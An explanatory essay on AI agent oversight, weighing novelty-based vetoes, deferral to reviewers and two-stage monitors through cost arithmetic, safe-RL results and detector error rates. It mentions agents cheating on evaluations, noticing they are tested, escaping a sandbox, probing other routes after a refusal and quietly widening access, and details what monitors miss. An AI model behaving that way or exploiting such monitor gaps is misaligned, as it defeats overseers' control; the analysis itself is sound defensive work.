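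The range gets narrower if unusual actions are worth more than average. If a harmless flagged action is worth $1,000 and other actions are still worth $100, the lower limit rises from $12,500 to $125,000. The range disappears when a harmless flagged action is worth about $40,000, because it is then 400 times as valuable as an ordinary one, and flagged actions are also 400 times as likely to do harm.

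A few very valuable actions can raise an average considerably, so $40,000 is less implausible for maintenance work than it sounds. If one in a thousand harmless flagged actions is worth $1 million, those actions alone add $1,000 to the average. With a hundred false alarms a day, the server agent would propose one about every ten days. A company that blocked it would probably never find out what it had lost, but would soon notice a deleted database, so its records could make the veto look better than it is.

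Blocking can also do damage. If stopping the agent in the middle of a task costs $2,000 in repairs, blocking a flagged action would make sense only if the harm from a dangerous action exceeded about $265,000.

### Does a veto keep an agent at its teachers' level?

If the reference distribution consists of what human experts do, a strict veto stops the agent from doing anything the experts don't do. Critics conclude that the agent can never be much better than the experts. Cohen and colleagues concede that staying close to a base policy "limits the upside of RL" (reinforcement learning). The Golden Handcuffs agent can't be the first to achieve something simple that none of its mentors can achieve.

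But an agent can outperform its teachers without doing anything new. It can take their best actions more consistently, or combine one expert's diagnosis with another's repair. A veto that checks each command separately allows such combinations, but one that checks whole trajectories might not. Vetoes therefore limit an agent much more where improvement depends on actions that no teacher would take, as with AlphaGo's move 37.

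Research on safe reinforcement learning gives some idea of how much performance agents lose to caution. In these experiments, agents earn a return for doing a task, and a penalty or violation is recorded when they break a safety rule. The evidence is indirect because most of the methods avoid harms a designer has specified rather than novelty.

The loss is sometimes small. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) reports results on *CarGoal*, a test in which a simulated car has to reach a series of goals. A rival method broke the safety rule in 6.56% of episodes and earned a return of 30.71, while the paper's more cautious method broke it in 0.48% and earned 28.61. The cautious method's return was about 7% lower, but it had 93% fewer violations. By the same reasoning as for the server agent, this is a good trade if a violation is worse than losing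 about 35 points, which is slightly more than a whole episode's return. On another of the four tasks the cautious method improved both figures, and on a third it reduced both violations and return.

Other comparisons are less favorable. *SB-TRPO* (2025) tested several methods on difficult simulated tasks, and the safer ones generally earned much less reward. On the harder tasks, some were safer only because they performed so badly that their rewards were mostly negative. *CAPSULE* (2026) tested an agent that is careful when its models of the world are uncertain. In one task, a competing method earned more reward because it ignored the safety rules.

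Some of the loss comes from badly designed caution. *COP-Q* (2026) describes two methods that were pessimistic about reward and safety separately. They had almost no safety costs but much lower returns than a method that accounted for how errors in the reward and safety estimates were related. Two methods in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduced costs substantially compared with an unrestricted agent and still earned competitive rewards.

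Caution may also hinder an agent mainly while it is learning. In *CRAX* (2026), the method that learned most efficiently also broke the rules most during training, although the differences between methods were small by the end. On two of the tasks, no method exceeded the safety limit, so the limit did not hold any of them back. Comparing only the finished agents would not show how many violations occurred during their training.

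A drop in measured performance can also exaggerate what a veto takes away. METR (2026) tried to estimate how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. Counting its cheating attempts as failures gave 11.3 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR considers neither figure reliable. But if a veto had blocked only the cheating, a score that counted cheating as success could have fallen far without any loss of useful work.

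### A cautious agent that outgrows its teacher

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, SOOPER, that starts with a cautious policy and can improve on it. Before each action, SOOPER adds the safety cost it has already incurred to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come. If the total reaches a fixed budget, the cautious policy takes over.

The pessimistic estimate includes a penalty that grows with the uncertainty of the agent's model of the world. Suppose the budget is 10, the agent has already used 4, and it expects a new maneuver to cost another 3. If the penalty for uncertainty is 5, the total is 12 and the cautious policy takes over. If more data reduces the penalty to 1, the total is only 8 and the agent may try the maneuver. (This leaves out discounting of future costs.)

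The agent practices in a simulation that it learned from its own experience. A simulated run ends whenever the cautious policy would have taken over, and the agent then gets a low estimate of what that policy would have earned. It therefore learns to look for strategies that earn more than the cautious policy without triggering it.

Wendl and colleagues proved that, with high probability, SOOPER stays within its safety budget in every episode and its performance approaches that of the best policy within that budget. They also report that it beat other methods on safety and performance in standard simulations, and they tested it on a real machine. So an agent that is cautious about the unfamiliar can still eventually outperform its teacher.

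Like the Golden Handcuffs agent, SOOPER needs a safe policy to fall back on. Unlike that agent, it also assumes that the designer specifies the safety cost and that small changes in an action have limited effects. Ebtekar and Cohen cite this work when they explain that an agent needs additional assumptions to tell opportunities from dangers in an unknown environment. The assumption about small changes is reasonable for a robot's movements but fails for the server agent, since one extra space in a command can delete a whole disk.

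### Proofs that nobody has written before

In mathematics, a result is often valuable only because it is new. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, has a test of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős problems, chose the ones he considered most interesting and difficult. All 68 were unsolved in August 2026.

In Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), five models had one attempt at each of 68 problems, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. Only GPT-6 Astra solved any. It disproved one conjecture with a counterexample, at a cost of $218, and proved another for $247. In further attempts with larger budgets and different setups, it solved three more, for a total of five. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the problems had been solved by October 29, many through a large release of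 proofs by OpenAI.

A check that rejected any result not already in the published literature would have rejected every one of these successes. A check on individual steps might have let many of them through. Adamczewski and Bloom note in *FrontierMath Erdős* that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas in new ways, and that even a famous problem may need only a small change to a known method. They consider it hard to quantify how novel a solution is, and experts may need time to decide whether it contains a significant new idea.

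Checking whether a proof is correct doesn't require measuring its novelty. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Because a model might cheat, the checking program compares the statement the model proved with a trusted copy of the problem, rejects proofs that assume the result or change the definitions, and runs separately from the computer environment where the model works. Someone could still have translated a problem into Lean incorrectly, and Lean may have bugs, but Epoch AI expects false proofs to pass very rarely.

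A proof can be tested without acting on it, so a failed attempt does little harm. Astra failed on 66 of the 68 problems in the official test, and the whole test cost roughly $20,000. But it may be impossible to find out what a database migration does to a live system without running it. If the server agent tried 68 new ways to migrate a hospital's database and 66 of them failed, the losses could be far greater.

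Even in mathematics, checking a result can take a lot of work. One AI disproof of an Erdős conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result the argument relied on. The check also covers only the finished proof. An agent with access to a computer could do something harmful while searching for a proof, although the models in this test had no internet access.

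Mathematics has a reliable test for new results, so it makes sense to judge them by that test instead of by their novelty. This doesn't show that new actions are safe where no such test exists.

### Asking instead of blocking

Deferring an unusual action for review can preserve much of what a veto would lose. A ten-minute review at $50 an hour costs about $8, much less than the $100 the company loses by blocking a harmless action.

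Whether deferral is better depends on how well the reviewer recognizes harmful actions. Suppose the reviewer approves every harmless action and recognizes half of the harmful ones. For the server agent's flagged actions, running them without review is best if the harm is below about $2,100, deferring is best if it is between $2,100 and $23,000, and blocking is best if it is higher. If the reviewer recognizes only 13.6% of harmful actions, as the paid testers of Claude Code did, deferral is best only between about $7,700 and $13,300. If the reviewer recognized every harmful action, deferral would be better than blocking no matter how large the harm.

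An agent can also defer to a bolder mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that more powerful or adventurous mentors could help their agent achieve things that ordinary mentors can't, if formal methods could establish that those mentors were safe. Without such proof, bolder mentors weaken the guarantee, because the agent may eventually repeat anything that any mentor has done. If each of ten mentors independently had a 1% chance of causing a certain catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them caused it would be almost 10%.

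### Making new actions familiar

A company can let its agent practice in a sandbox before the agent acts on a real system. Each harmless trial adds to an action's track record, so a new action may become routine within a day. AlphaGo similarly played thousands of games against versions of itself, where the only consequence of a terrible move was losing to another copy of the program.

The number of trials needed depends on the stakes. If an action has a benefit of $100 and a possible harm of $1 million, the probability of harm must be below about 0.01%. By the 3/*n* rule, the company would need 30,000 harmless trials. That may be feasible for a script that takes a second to run, but not for a migration that takes a day.

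The trials also have to resemble the real situation. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground by exploiting a flaw in the simulator. More practice in that simulator would not show how well the robot moved on a real floor.

Language models may also realize that they are being tested. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment and was often aware of its situation. A clean record in a sandbox is weaker evidence of safety if the agent might behave differently outside it. An agent may also escape the sandbox and do real harm during the trial, as the Hugging Face incident showed.

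### Matching the threshold to the stakes

A company can set different novelty thresholds for different actions, letting the agent try new things where mistakes would do little harm and being stricter where they would do more.

If novelty scores follow the two bell curves used earlier to compare thresholds, and a harmless action is still worth $100, the best thresholds are:

| Harm from a harmful action | Harmless actions blocked | Harmful actions blocked | Benefit lost per day | Harm prevented per day |
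|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.12% | 55% | $1,200 | $5,500 |
| $100,000 | 1% | 80% | $10,400 | $80,000 |
| $1 million | 5.7% | 94% | $57,000 | $943,000 |

At the 1% threshold, blocking costs more than it saves if the harm is below $12,500. A higher threshold makes blocking worthwhile at $10,000, because the actions above it are much more likely to be harmful. When the harm is $1 million, it is worth blocking more than five times as many harmless actions to catch most of the harmful ones that the 1% threshold misses.

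Setting thresholds this way requires an estimate of how much damage each action could do, which a novelty score doesn't provide.

### When the harm is permanent

Supporters of strict vetoes argue that losing capability is acceptable if the alternative is an irreversible disaster. A company that blocks a good idea can often try it later, but it can't recover patients' scans after deleting the only copy. Cohen and colleagues call staying close to a base policy "a reasonable attempt to avoid catastrophic policies", even though it reduces performance.

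This argument is strongest if a veto only delays the benefit. Suppose the company can approve a new security certificate tomorrow, and a day's delay costs $5. *V* is then $5 instead of $100, and blocking a flagged action is worthwhile if the possible harm exceeds about $625. But some actions lose much of their value when delayed, such as a security update installed after an intruder has exploited the flaw it fixes, and the damage from a delay can also be permanent.

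If the possible harm is so large that almost any risk is unacceptable, the company shouldn't allow the agent's ordinary actions either. Because the detector misses some harmful actions, the server agent reaches this point when the possible harm is about $5 million. A stricter novelty threshold would raise that figure somewhat, but reducing the harm could help much more. If a separate backup reduced the cost of a deleted database from $10 million to $10,000, the company could let the agent run even the actions that the original detector flagged.

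## Using novelty together with other evidence

Whether an unusual action is worth running depends on how likely it is to do harm, how bad the harm would be and whether anyone could undo it. A novelty score measures none of these directly, but a designer can combine it with evidence that does. The score can then have one of three roles:

- As a verdict, it blocks an action by itself.
- As a trigger, it selects actions for closer inspection.
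- As a measure of trust, it indicates how much weight to give a separate prediction of harm.

Blocking actions because they are novel is justified only if novelty tracks danger well enough. Using novelty to trigger an inspection can work even with many false alarms, if inspections take little effort. Novelty can also help decide how much to trust a separate predictor of danger. For that use, it has to track the predictor's mistakes, but it doesn't have to track danger itself.

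### Two predictions of 0.1%

Suppose the server agent's harm classifier assigns a 0.1% risk both to restarting a web server and to a kind of firewall change that nobody has tried before. The training data contain thousands of restarts, and about one in a thousand did harm, so the estimate for the restart comes almost directly from recorded outcomes. For the firewall change, the classifier extrapolates from other commands.

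Suppose also that the classifier's predictions for unfamiliar actions are sound 70% of the time and worthless the other 30%. When a prediction is worthless, the best remaining estimate is the average risk of the agent's flagged actions, which is about 0.8%. The risk of the firewall change is then

0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 0.8% = 0.31%.

This is three times the classifier's figure, but the change is still 99.7% likely to be harmless. If the possible harm is $5,000, a reviewer who always recognizes harm saves an average of $5 on the restart and about $15 on the firewall change. A ten-minute review costs about $8, so the company should review the firewall change and let the restart run without review. It should block neither, because under the rule for vetoes, blocking an action worth $100 makes sense only if the risk is above about 2%.

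The same correction can also lower an estimate. If the classifier gave the firewall change a 10% risk, the corrected figure would be about 7%. Novelty is a reason to doubt high risk estimates as well as low ones.

For this purpose, novelty should be measured against the classifier's training examples, which may differ a lot from the agent's own history. For example, the agent might run a command every night that appears in none of those examples.

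The 30% has to come from comparing past predictions with what happened, which takes a lot of data when harm is rare. By the 3/*n* rule, it would take 3,000 harmless unfamiliar actions to show that their average risk is below 0.1%. The server agent's detector flags that many in a month, but the actions vary, so their average risk may not apply to the next one it flags.

This use of novelty also doesn't catch confident mistakes on familiar actions. A classifier trained on thousands of harmless volume deletions could rate the deletion of a live database as low risk, and a low novelty score would make that rating look reliable.

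### Google's two-stage detector

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, which was in private preview in September 2026, uses novelty to decide which sessions to examine closely. It analyzes the logs of agents that companies run on Google's platform. According to Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*, a fast statistical pass scans all the traffic for unusual sessions. A language model then examines those sessions in depth and explains its verdict. If a case needs more attention, a further layer looks at individual tool calls and their parameters.

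Google's example is an agent that looks up items in a company's inventory. A user asks for 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the same tool repeatedly, starting further down the list each time, until it has retrieved the whole catalog. No call produces an error or openly breaks a rule. The statistical pass flags the session for the number and repetition of its calls. The language model then processes the full exchange and classifies it as systematic scraping of the catalog by the user. It rates the finding critical with a probability of 95% and recommends limiting or blocking the user's access to the tool.

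This division of labor makes sense because repetition alone can't distinguish scraping from an annual stock count, but reading the conversation might. If the 95% is the system's confidence score, though, it isn't a 95% chance of harm. Google Cloud's reference documentation defines that score as the likelihood that a session contains a "true anomaly", and its *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* says the system looks for suspicious intent and policy violations as well as unusual behavior.

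The detector also runs outside the live path so it doesn't slow the agent down. Developers can have an application block later tool calls when a finding exceeds chosen thresholds for severity and probability, but by then the user may already have much of the catalog.

### What the first stage lets through

The language model examines only the sessions that the statistical pass has flagged, so the system can't catch a harmful session that looks statistically ordinary. Google also runs a separate service, Agent Threat Detection, which monitors for malicious activity such as connections to known bad addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*. A routine deletion of the wrong volume could get past both because it is neither unusual nor a known attack.

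Google's documentation gives no false-alarm or miss rates for Agent Anomaly Detection, so its accuracy is unknown to outsiders. Anthropic, however, has broken down the error rates of Claude Code's auto mode, which also has two stages, although neither measures novelty. gu-log (2026) summarizes them:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
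| Misses on 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms, but it also dismissed about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage had caught. A second stage that can only clear flags can reduce false alarms, but it can't increase the number of overeager actions caught.

If the server agent's novelty detector had a second stage like Anthropic's, false alarms would fall from 100 a day to about five, and the share of harmful actions caught would fall from 80% to 71%. Precision would rise from 0.8% to about 13%. The company could then lower the novelty threshold to catch more harmful actions. On the two bell curves used earlier, a threshold that flags 5.7% of harmless actions catches 94% of harmful ones. After the second stage, the system would catch 84% of harmful actions,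 with about 27 false alarms a day. This estimate is probably optimistic, because strange-looking sessions may be harder for a language model to clear than Anthropic's ordinary tool calls.

Sending a random sample of unflagged actions to the language model would help the company estimate what the detector misses, but it would prevent little harm. The original detector misses one harmful action every five days. Inspecting 1% of the unflagged actions would add about 99 inspections a day and find one of these misses about every 500 days.

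Snowflake tested its two-stage system more thoroughly. In that system, a light model screens for dangerous activity and a stronger one examines whatever the first flags. Three reasoning models independently reviewed every session in the test, including those the system had judged harmless, and people examined the cases where the models disagreed. This kind of review can reveal dangerous activity that the first stage missed, although it would be expensive to do every day. Snowflake has not published how many misses it found.

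Another solution is to choose which actions to inspect by their possible consequences instead of their rarity. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes a check called Policy Guardian for commands that the Gemini assistant tries to run. Simple rules quickly pass routine operations, and a language model compares ambiguous or riskier commands with the user's request and the session history. Such a system can have the language model check a deletion because deletions are destructive, even if the agent deletes files every day.

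### What other signals add

Other signals can fill some of the gaps in a novelty score, but each has its own:

| Signal | What it can catch that novelty misses | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Permission and scope | Common actions that nobody authorized | Authorized actions that go wrong |
| Irreversibility | Common actions that nobody could repair | Damage done before the repair |
| Predicted side effects | Common actions with unwanted results | Effects outside the prediction |
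| Size of the possible harm | Common actions on valuable systems | How likely the harm is |

To predict side effects, the company could run an action on a copy of its servers and list everything that changed. If the nightly clean-up was about to delete the only good backup, the list would include that backup along with hundreds of junk files, and someone or something would have to recognize that the backup mattered. The copy also wouldn't show effects on a customer's or supplier's computers.

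Anthropic has used a scale from 0 to 10 to grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Overwriting a scratch file is a 0, deleting rows from a production database is a 7, and leaking a company's entire source code is a 10. The scale combines the size of a harm with its reversibility, which makes it convenient for ranking incidents after they happen. It is less informative before an action runs, because a check that considered only the kind of action and the system it affects could give a correct deletion of outdated rows the same 7 as a disastrous one.

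Whether an action is permitted depends on what somebody asked for or allowed. Ordinary permissions list the actions an agent can take, but they don't determine whether a particular use of them is acceptable. Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call* (2026) describes a check in which a language model compares each proposed tool call with the user's request and with company rules written in plain language. If the call fails either test, the check blocks it before it runs.

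In Google's example, a finance team's agent may email unreleased results only to company addresses, such as the controller's. The agent then reads a planning document containing a hidden instruction to delete draft forecasts. The check blocks the deletion because the user never asked for it. It would do so even if the agent had deleted drafts so often that a novelty check would classify the deletion as ordinary.

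Google warns that the verdicts can vary and recommends a trial run before enforcing them. The language model also needs the relevant facts. Without the date of the earnings announcement, it can't reliably determine whether the results are still secret.

Scope is hardest to judge when permitted and forbidden objects are close together. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes a stress test that put them side by side. Auto mode failed to stop 115 of the 142 actions (81%) that exceeded the agent's authority, and it blocked 22 of the 111 that were within it. This is a secondhand account of a small test designed to be difficult, so the 81% miss rate shouldn't replace Anthropic's 17% as an estimate for everyday use. But an agent working on a test volume next to a live one is in much the same position as the agents in the stress test.

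Information about what a person is authorized to do can remove many false alarms when the scope of that authorization is clear. Snowflake tried its system on about 6,000 sessions by staff whose job is to attack the company's own systems. It initially found risky activity by all of them, but raised no alerts once it accounted for what they were authorized to test. In a separate trial on about 12,000 sessions by engineers, it flagged three people. One case was a real incident, in which an agent had ended a process for all users of a shared workspace. The other two were ordinary development work that resembled network mapping.

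### Behavioral twins

In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) show why some of these distinctions require knowing what an action is directed at. They wanted to find AI agents that employees were running on Windows computers without approval. An agent typically keeps a connection open to a language model and runs commands between messages, so looking for that pattern seems natural.

The problem is that other software does the same. Canale and Soulis divide what a detector can observe about a program *p* into its behavior, β(*p*), and its identity, ι(*p*). Behavior includes the processes it starts and the timing of its connections. Identity includes the name of the software and of the service it contacts. Two programs *a* and *b* are behavioral twins if

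β(*a*) = β(*b*) but ι(*a*) ≠ ι(*b*).

Any detector that uses only β must give both programs the same result. If one is an agent and the other isn't, the detector will be wrong about one of them.

For their experiment, they wrote 12 artificial agents and 9 harmless workloads and ran the whole set five times on one laptop. Three of the harmless programs were twins of agents. They ran the same scripts, with the same commands and the same pattern of connections, but contacted a software library or an office service instead of a language model. Two detection rules used only behavior, and a third detector also checked which service the program was contacting:

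| Detector | Agents found | Twins wrongly flagged | Other harmless programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior, certain kinds of program | 9 of 12 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 6 |
| Behavior, any program | 10 of 12 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 6 |
| Behavior and identity | 12 of 12 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 6 |

The perfect score in the last row overstates the detector's reliability. An agent counted as found if the detector caught it in most of the five runs, and the detector missed two of the agents in two runs each. Canale and Soulis also corrected their detector after seeing some of its errors on the same programs. In a separate test, the detector missed an agent that reached its language model through an unlisted intermediary, because it couldn't identify the service.

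They were looking for agents rather than harm, and an unapproved agent may be harmless. But the argument also applies to any score computed from behavior alone, including a novelty score. The server agent's nightly backup to store-12 and its copy to store-14 are behaviorally almost identical. If outsiders can read store-14, the copy is a leak, but only information about the destination shows this.

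Canale and Soulis acknowledge that real programs are rarely exact twins and that finer details of timing might separate many of them. But looking up the service directly is simpler than inferring it from timing, at least when its name is available.

### A test of irreversibility

*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* reports that comparing changes with their reversals gave no advantage in detecting faults, although irreversibility seems like a promising signal to combine with novelty.

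The detector has two learned models. One estimates how likely the next state *s*′ is, given the current state *s* and the action *a*. The other works backwards and estimates how likely *s* is, given *s*′ and *a*. The detector calculates

log *q*(forward) − log *q*(reverse),

measures how far this is from its normal value at that point in a run, and averages the result over the last 20 steps.

The researchers tested it in six simulated environments, including a lunar lander, a walking humanoid and the game Breakout. They trained ten agents in each and introduced four kinds of fault, such as noisy sensors and a stuck motor. To avoid mistaking the normal progress of a run for a fault, they compared each step after a fault with the same step in a matching run without one.

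The detector averaged 0.958, the best of the fifteen compared, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A well-known rival based on prediction error averaged 0.917. From these scores alone, the researchers could have credited the improvement to irreversibility.

However, the paper also tested a control that used only the forward model, with the same adjustments and averaging. The control did just as well. The full detector scored 0.002 lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.42), and raised the alarm about two steps later. The improvement over other methods seems to have come from averaging over several steps, adjusting for the stage of the run and taking the agent's action into account. The paper recommends the simpler forward-only version.

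In a further test in Breakout, the raw difference between the two models scored 0.491, which is no better than guessing, while its distance from the normal value, in either direction, scored 0.922. The detector was therefore computing another kind of novelty score, based on how unusual the difference was. A change that was harder than usual to reverse was not in itself a sign of a fault.

Irreversibility may still be useful for safety despite this result. The reverse model measures how well one can guess the previous state, not whether one can restore it. It's easy to guess that a deleted volume used to exist, but restoring its contents requires a backup. To decide about a real action, the company needs to know whether it can restore the earlier state, how long that would take, and what damage would occur in the meantime.

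### A decision table

Combining novelty with practical reversibility gives a simple rule for the server agent:

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | Run it | Test it in a sandbox, then run it if nothing important is lost |
| **Unfamiliar** | Run it and log it for review | Ask a person, with the results of a sandbox test if possible |

In the table, novelty alone never blocks an action. A high novelty score only adds a log entry when the action is easy to undo, but requires a human decision when the action is hard to undo.

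This would greatly reduce the reviewers' work. If 5% of the agent's actions are hard to undo and novelty is unrelated to reversibility, a person would spend 50 minutes a day reviewing about five actions, instead of reviewing 101. Another 495 would need a sandbox test, which is practical only if the tests are automatic.

The company should treat an unfamiliar action as hard to undo until it has evidence to the contrary. A claim that an action is reversible is a prediction, and such predictions deserve less trust when nobody has tried the action. The company could often get this evidence by first saving a copy of the affected system and testing whether it can restore the copy.

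Applied to some of the earlier cases, the table gives mixed results:

| Case | Novelty | Apparently easy to undo? | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install a new supplier's security certificate | High | Yes | Run and log | The useful change goes ahead |
| Move a database in a new way | High | No | Ask a person | Depends on the reviewer |
| Delete a volume that holds live data | Low | No | Test in a sandbox | Caught if the test shows what is on the volume |
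| Copy customer data to store-14 | Low | Yes | Run | Missed if outsiders can read it |
| Look for another way in after a refusal | Low | Yes | Run | Missed |
| Gradually take over access to payroll | Low | Yes | Run | Missed |
| Restart a server with the password bug | Low | Yes | Run | Missed |

The clearest gains from combining novelty with other evidence are the certificate, which a novelty veto would have blocked, and the volume deletion, which a novelty trigger would have let through. But stopping the deletion still depends on judging reversibility correctly. PocketOS had backups on the same volume as its data, so a check only for whether backups existed would have marked the deletion as easy to undo and let it run.

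Two of the missed cases involve disclosure, which is easy to misclassify as reversible. The company can delete the copy on store-14 or the file of passwords, but it can't make anyone forget what they have read. A check that defines "undo" as restoring the company's own files would get both cases wrong.

A permission check could catch the search for another way in, the growing access to payroll and perhaps the copy to store-14, if the company had specified who may use which systems. It wouldn't catch the password bug, because the restarts are authorized. Finding that leak would require checking the effects of a restart, including which employees can read the new file.
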